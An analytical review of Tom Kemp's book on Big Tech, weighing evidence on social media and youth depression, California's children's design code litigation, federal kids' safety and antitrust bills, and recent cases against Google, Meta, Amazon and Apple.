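Newer studies disagree about whether heavier social media use leads to later depression in young people. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar, Shim and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use, which is evidence against the idea that unhappy children simply go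 online more. But University of Manchester researchers who followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three years found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

Experiments are better at testing cause and effect, but most have involved adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram benefit. The data came from the same collaboration with Meta that Kemp distrusted, so Meta's involvement did not guarantee results that suited the company. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames phones and social media for much of the crisis, and Zach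 Rausch replied that Ferguson had included experiments with very short breaks, when people may feel worse because they miss the apps.

They also argue that such experiments miss the harm to groups. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, but might be better off if they all quit. That is plausible, though much harder to test. The evidence so far makes it credible that social media does a small amount of harm on average, and perhaps more to some girls, but it does not establish that social media caused most of the increases Kemp lists.

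### Kemp's road map for children

Kemp does not want to keep children offline, because they will need to be comfortable with technology. He compares his proposals to booster seats and bans on lead paint. His main proposal is a national age-appropriate design code, under which any service likely to attract children must consider their privacy and safety from the start.

Kemp would ban behavioural advertising to children and the sale of their data. He would require services to set children's privacy to the highest level and turn off autoplay, notifications and location by default. Services could no longer reward streaks (unbroken runs of daily use) or encourage children to chase likes and followers, and they would have to provide save buttons so that a child could stop partway through a task. Companies would also have to assess each service's impact on children, audit their AI for harm and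 give academics and nonprofits access to their data. The government would fund more research and run public health messages about screen addiction and cyberbullying, like those about tobacco, and schools would cover both in health lessons.

Most of these measures are cheap, and a child or parent could reverse many of the defaults, so the measures are easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a ban on social media. A requirement to protect children from harmful content is harder to justify, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

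Kemp takes Britain's children's code, which Beeban Kidron's 5Rights Foundation championed, as his model. He credits it with hundreds of changes. For example, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. Companies announced many such changes shortly before the code's grace period ended in September 2021, so the code probably influenced the companies' decisions.

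Kemp's example of the code's enforcement is less convincing. In the excerpt, he mentions that the British regulator intended to fine TikTok £27 million. The regulator later dropped one of its provisional findings and fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023. That fine was for breaches of general data protection law between 2018 and 2020, before the code took effect.

### California's design code in court

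California passed its own code unanimously in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued that December. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by turning its members into state-deputized censors, according to Reuters (2026). On this argument, companies unsure what might harm a child would remove lawful material, and adults would lose access to it too. Attorney General Rob Bonta replied that the law was about product design, including "manipulative techniques to prod [children] to spend hours on end online", as quoted by Legal Newsline.

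A district judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the state could not enforce the required impact assessments, because they would make companies give opinions on harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it. It sent most of the other questions back to the judge, who blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

In the latest ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (12 March 2026), the Ninth Circuit revived much of the law. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its application to one company. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content, but the law could also cover ride-sharing or payment apps if enough children used them.

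The judges also revived a requirement to estimate users' ages. The district judge had feared that companies would need to collect sensitive data to comply. But the state had offered evidence of methods that needed no extra data, and a company could avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children.

NetChoice did better against the restrictions on data use and dark patterns, which the judges found too vague because they relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. Sexual exploitation clearly qualifies, but lost sleep or hurt feelings might or might not. A company could face penalties of up to $7,500 per child without knowing in advance what the law prohibited. The state wanted to borrow the "best interests" standard from custody cases, but family judges apply that standard to one child with a full factual record, not to millions of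 users.

The ruling took effect on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The table compares the result with Kemp's road map.

| Kemp's proposal | California's code | Status after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest privacy settings by default | Included | In effect |
| Location off by default | Limits on collecting precise location | In effect |
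| No sale of children's data | Limits on selling unnecessary data | Blocked as vague |
| No behavioural advertising to children | Limits on profiling | Blocked as vague |
| No dark patterns | Included, with conditions | Blocked as vague |
| Impact assessments | Included | Blocked on free-speech grounds |
| Autoplay off, no rewards for streaks | Disclosure in the impact assessment only | Blocked with the assessments |

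California thus kept many of the privacy settings but lost most of the provisions that would have limited features designed to keep users engaged. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the decision "a huge win" for children, while NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged remained blocked.

Lawyers disagree about a further duty that would require companies to enforce their own published policies. Wiley lists it as in effect, but Holland & Knight (2026) considers it still blocked because the state did not appeal that part. A footnote in the ruling confirms that it was not at issue. Holland & Knight also warns that NetChoice could seek another injunction and that the vague terms appear in other states' codes.

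A more specific California law, Senate Bill 976, has fared better in court. It bars social media companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in September 2025 but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the law in August 2026, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of users' interests and not protected speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that Meta, Google and TikTok again failed to have the law paused later that month. These rulings are encouraging for Kemp's proposals on autoplay and notifications, because a company can tell far more easily whether it has turned off a feature than whether it has harmed a child's well-being.

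### The federal bills

Federal law protects children's online privacy only until they turn 13. A service for a general audience must comply only if it actually knows that a user is that young, so it has a reason not to find out users' ages. The book discusses four bills that would go further. One would extend privacy protections to teenagers up to 16 and ban behavioural advertising to them, and another would ban autoplay and streaks for children. None had passed by the end of 2022.

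The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has come closest to addressing Kemp's concerns about design. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026, the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers still had to settle their differences before any bill could become law.

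The House and Senate disagree mainly about a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to young users. The House left it out of its version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote KOSA, called a revised House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). Supporters of the duty argue that without it, companies can comply with a list of required settings while inventing new ways to hook children. The American Psychological Association supported KOSA in 2023 as a step toward accountability. The American Civil Liberties Union feared that state officials would decide what counted as harmful and cut LGBTQ teenagers off from information.

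Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and online media, suggested to Scientific American an approach that is closer to Kemp's and would not require officials to judge what children read. She argued that treating people's data with respect would reduce many safety risks, partly because limits on data could weaken the algorithms that push extreme content.

### California's rules on automated decisions

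CalPrivacy adopted its rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, three months after Kemp became director. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover companies that use technology to make significant decisions about people's work, education, housing, health care or access to financial services. The company must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human with the power to change the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully.

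The rules are much narrower than the July 2023 draft that Kemp quoted in his annotations. That draft covered any technology that processed personal information to make a decision or "facilitate human decision-making", and it expressly included profiling. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The agency also removed requirements on behavioural advertising and the training of AI. As a result, the rules cover the biased hiring systems Kemp worried about but not the feeds central to his argument about AI.

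Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the earlier drafts went beyond the agency's authority over privacy and would cost too much. The agency had estimated first-year costs of about $3.5 billion for the whole package, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Privacy advocates and unions objected to the cuts, warning that companies could escape the rules by putting a person at the end of an automated process. To prevent this, the final text requires that person to understand the system's output, have the authority to overrule it and consider other relevant information. But the system would still fall outside the rules if a manager met all three conditions and followed its recommendation nearly every time.

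## Market concentration and antitrust law

### From railroads to platforms

The book's introduction opens in 1869, when Leland Stanford drove the golden spike that completed the first railroad across the United States. Stanford and three partners owned the Central Pacific Railroad. Kemp writes that they turned an investment of $15,800 into profits of over $200 million, about $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars, while dominating California's freight and politics. He then describes later dominant companies: Standard Oil; AT&T, which dominated telecommunications for over a century until its break-up in 1983; and General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, which made 80% of the world's cars until 1950.

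Kemp considers Big Tech more powerful than any earlier corporate giant, such as GM. In 2022 the five Big Tech companies made up nearly a fifth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while GM alone made up about 3% in 1955. Google had 4.3 billion users, over half the world's population, while GM took more than a century to sell 500 million cars.

Neither comparison shows monopoly power, which in antitrust law means the power to control prices or shut out rivals in a particular market. Five companies sharing a fifth of the index average just under 4% each, not much more than GM's share. A company's market value also reflects the profits investors expect from all its businesses, including those with strong competitors. User counts don't show monopoly power either, because people can use several free services at once. Kemp's own figures include evidence against monopoly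 power in social media. TikTok reached a billion users in five years, three years faster than Meta, so a newcomer could still grow very quickly.

Hovenkamp's *Tech Monopoly* considers whether the size of these companies is itself an antitrust problem or only market power should matter. Kemp often moves between the two views. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast he called all five companies monopolies, but he is more careful in his book's introduction, where he calls Google a monopoly in search and says Apple and Google share the market for phone operating systems and app stores. He also cites a New York Times reporter who spent six weeks trying to avoid all five companies and found it impossible, partly because apps such as Netflix and Uber run on their cloud or mapping services. Her experience is better evidence of dependence than a share price, but it shows dependence on the group rather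 than on any one company.

### How the companies stay dominant

A service has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Each friend who joins Facebook gives a user another reason to be there, and each click on a search result helps Google rank later results. Users get locked in when a service is not interoperable, meaning it cannot exchange messages or data with rivals. Phone customers can change carriers and still call everyone they know, but people who leave Facebook can no longer contact their friends there.

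Kemp also objects that the companies both run marketplaces and compete in them. On Serious Privacy he said they put their own apps and products at the top of search results, a practice known as self-preferencing. Critics also accuse Amazon of watching which products sell well and then selling copies under its Amazon Basics brand, which does not pay the fees that outside sellers do. Kemp cites a February 2023 Bloomberg report that Amazon was taking half of outside sellers' sales on average, after raising its fees six years in a row.

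Apple's 30% commission on in-app purchases raises the same problem, since Apple's own apps are exempt. Spotify stopped accepting Apple's billing in July 2023 to avoid the charge. Kemp puts ordinary payment fees at between 0.5% and 5%. Paul Breitbarth, the host of Serious Privacy, suggested that developers were also paying for security and a well-run store. Kemp replied that reviewing apps cost Apple a couple of hundred million dollars a year, while the store brought in at least $20 billion. He gave no source, and his cost figure leaves out the operating system and developer tools. If the figures are roughly right, they suggest that Apple faces little pressure to lower its commission, but they do not show what a fair rate would be.

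Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Kemp cites one observer's estimate of $20 billion a year as of 2023, equal to three quarters of Apple's research budget. Many people never change a default, so a rival with a better search engine might still struggle to reach them.

Finally, the companies buy other businesses. Kemp counts over 600 acquisitions, most of them unchallenged, while SOMO's *Challenging Big Tech* puts the total at more than 1,000 in ten years. Neither total distinguishes buying a future rival from buying a small team with useful skills. Regulators challenged Microsoft's $69 billion deal to buy the games company Activision, but in July 2023 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to block it.

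### Effects on users and the press

Kemp calls the companies "too big to care", a phrase he also used on Tech Intersect's *Tom Kemp on Containing Big Tech and Digital Privacy*. He reasons that users accept the terms of a company with no serious rival, so it loses few customers if it collects too much data or neglects security.

The argument for more competition is persuasive on privacy, because a rival could win customers by collecting less data. It is weaker on addiction and disinformation. Companies that compete for attention have a reason to make their products harder to put down, and Meta and YouTube responded to TikTok's rise with endless feeds of short videos.

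Kemp argued that when Google or Facebook shows a news story's headline and summary, many people read no further, so the platform keeps their attention and the advertising revenue that comes with it. Google also runs the main tools that news publishers use to sell advertising space and advertisers use to buy it, as well as the exchange between them. Kemp compared this to one person being the pitcher, the hitter and the umpire in a baseball game.

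### Kemp's remedy and the bills

The synopsis on Kemp's website mentions a road map at the end of chapter 8 but does not list its recommendations. He gave his clearest public account of the remedy in the Serious Privacy interview, where Breitbarth said he could hear "between the lines" that Kemp wanted to break up some of the companies. Kemp did not disagree, and offered Google's advertising business as an example because the European Commission had just suggested splitting it. He objected in general to companies that trade in marketplaces they own.

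Kemp cited two precedents for break-ups. He said that the break-up of AT&T set off a revolution in telecommunications, and that the government's case against Microsoft over its Internet Explorer browser made room for companies such as Google. The Microsoft case does not support break-ups, however, because an appeals court overturned the order to split the company in 2001, and Microsoft settled by accepting limits on its conduct.

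Kemp named no bill in the interview. The annotations follow several, mostly through progress reports and quotations from other people. SiliconANGLE says each chapter ends with a collection of American and European laws and proposals, so a bill's appearance in the book doesn't mean Kemp endorses it either. These are the four main federal bills in the annotations.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
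|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) | Stop the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products, and require some access for rivals | Reintroduced in June 2023 |
| Open App Markets Act | Let developers tell customers about lower prices elsewhere, and open phones to other app stores and payment systems | Introduced in 2021, stalled after a Senate committee approved it, reintroduced in 2025 |
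| AMERICA Act | Stop a large company from running an advertising marketplace while representing its buyers and sellers | Introduced in March 2023 |
| Journalism Competition and Preservation Act | Let publishers bargain jointly with platforms, which would have to negotiate in good faith | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2023 |

The Congressional Research Service report *Antitrust Reform and Big Tech Firms* sorts such proposals into five kinds, including conduct rules set in advance, structural separation and interoperability mandates. The AMERICA Act, which would require structural separation, comes closest to the position Kemp described to Breitbarth. AICOA and the Open App Markets Act address his complaints about self-preferencing and commissions but would not break up the companies.

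Kemp blames lobbying for the failure of the bills in 2022. He cites an estimate of $264 million spent against AICOA and the Open App Markets Act, attributing it only to "one group". According to an opinion essay in the Washington Post, four companies spent $250 million, including advertising, public relations and extra campaign contributions, or about 0.1% of their combined annual profits. The estimates are similar, but neither shows that the money decided the outcome. The essay also cited extreme partisanship as a cause. Of the bills' two main champions in the House, Ken Buck has since lost the chairmanship of the antitrust subcommittee and David Cicilline has left Congress.

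### Objections and replies

Opponents of these bills point to the benefits of large platforms. Cato Institute's *Big Tech Antitrust* (2022) urges lawmakers to recognise the "huge consumer surplus" they generate, meaning the value people get beyond what they pay. Search and maps cost users no money, and an Amazon Basics cable may be cheaper than a branded one and just as good. Supermarkets also sell their own brands next to other companies' products, and few people object.

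The usual reply is that a supermarket faces competition from nearby shops. A witness in the House Antitrust Subcommittee's *Reviving Competition, Part 1* (2021) said that platforms clone other companies' products and then steer users to the clones. An inventor who expects this may not develop the next product, and shoppers never see that loss. The witness wanted a rule against discrimination by platforms.

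Writing a rule that bans only harmful self-preferencing is difficult. In Senate testimony, Francis (2023) called such harmful conduct "possible but elusive" and thought a narrower rule than AICOA's could deal with it. He thought the bill's requirement to show harm to competition would probably be ineffective, and that its general defence for companies was too narrow and demanding. Lawyers also disagree about whether a new law is necessary. Antitrust Chronicle's *Interoperability* (2021) includes one essay that calls self-preferencing an "improbable problem" and another on how it can already violate the Sherman Act, America's main law against monopolies.

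Security is the main objection to opening up phones and messaging services. Francis warned that AICOA's access and interoperability mandates would threaten users. *Congress Should Avoid an App Store Crack-Up* (Jamison, 2025) argued that the Open App Markets Act would weaken security and reduce choice. It noted that Apple's store already offers nearly two million apps from over 815,000 publishers. Those numbers show plenty of competition among apps, but not the competition between app stores that would push down the commission.

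*Equitable Interoperability* supports such mandates, arguing that interoperability lets newcomers join a network and compete without much regulation of the product itself. A small messaging service could attract customers from its first day if its users could still reach their friends on WhatsApp. Security remains an objection, since each connection to an outside company gives attackers another possible way in, but that risk is also a reason to set standards that outside companies must meet.

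Critics of Big Tech disagree about news bargaining laws. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to bargain with news businesses over the use of their work. Kemp explains the reasoning behind the law and quotes Doctorow's objection at length. Doctorow argues that such laws make publishers "partners with the tech giants", because papers that depend on a share of the platforms' profits have a reason to want those profits to grow. He would rather break up the advertising business, ban surveillance advertising and open up app stores.

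Doctorow calls the AMERICA Act an "incredible" opportunity for the press. He estimates that if platforms took only 10% of advertising money, publishers could earn 20% more while advertisers paid 20% less. The arithmetic is right if platforms now take 40%, leaving publishers $60 of every $100 spent. If advertisers instead paid $80 and platforms kept $8, publishers would receive $72. The estimate depends on smaller, separate companies being able to run the system for a fraction of today's price, which nobody has tested.

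Supporters of bargaining laws can answer that newspapers need money now and that a break-up would take years. Canada's experience provides evidence for both sides. Google agreed in November 2023 to pay publishers C$100 million a year, but Meta had already begun blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, so publishers lost a way to reach their readers.

### The cases and laws since 2023

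The search case against Google is the strongest support for Kemp's diagnosis, though it does not support him on breaking companies up. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through payments for default placement like the one Kemp describes. In September 2025 he declined to break up the company. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but let it keep paying to be the default. ITIF's *DMA for the USA?* (2025) reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar said these limited remedies showed why Congress should pass rules such as AICOA, though the paper itself agrees with Mehta.

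A second judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two of the markets for online advertising technology. The ruling also supports Kemp's diagnosis, and it concerns the part of the industry where he was most open to a break-up. The judge left the remedy to a separate decision, and the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

In the Meta case, by contrast, a federal judge decided in November 2025 that Meta was not a monopolist and had not bought Instagram and WhatsApp illegally to protect a monopoly. The judge counted TikTok and YouTube as Meta's competitors, so their rapid growth, which Kemp cites as a sign of Big Tech's reach, helped to defeat the monopoly claim. Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *The long game* (2025), found the decision galling because Mark Zuckerberg had said explicitly that the purchases were meant to reduce competition.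 That intent matters, but it does not prove that Meta still had monopoly power years later. The ruling does not support Kemp's diagnosis of Meta or a break-up of the company.

The cases against Amazon and Apple are weaker evidence because their allegations have not been proved. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other websites (Congressional Research Service, 2023). If that is true, Amazon's fees raise prices even for people who shop elsewhere. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 over its control of the iPhone, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025.

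The games company Epic sued Apple over its app store rules and lost most of its antitrust claims, which counts against Kemp's diagnosis. But the judge ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways to pay. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through those links, and in April 2025 the judge found that it had wilfully violated the order. This supports part of Kemp's remedy, since it shows how a company that still runs a marketplace can undermine a rule about its conduct.

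GW Competition Lab's *America-First Leadership On Tech Innovation* notes that the federal cases begun under President Biden continued under President Trump. By November 2025, however, Congress had passed none of the four bills, nor the App Store Freedom Act, a newer House bill that would impose interoperability requirements on Apple and Google. Supporters were still campaigning, including The Tech Oversight Project, the advocacy group that published *Breaking Up Google*. The deadlock supports Kemp's pessimism about Washington, but it does not show whether the bills would work.

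Europe has gone furthest with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers". The European Commission identifies these companies mainly by their revenue or market value and their number of users, so Kemp's figures on size are much more relevant to this kind of law than to a monopoly case. All five Big Tech companies qualified in 2023, along with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' and must let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers in this way, and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent to combine people's data. The Commission has shown that a regulator can enforce conduct rules, which supports their place among Kemp's possible remedies, but the fines are not evidence of whether smaller companies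 have won customers as a result.
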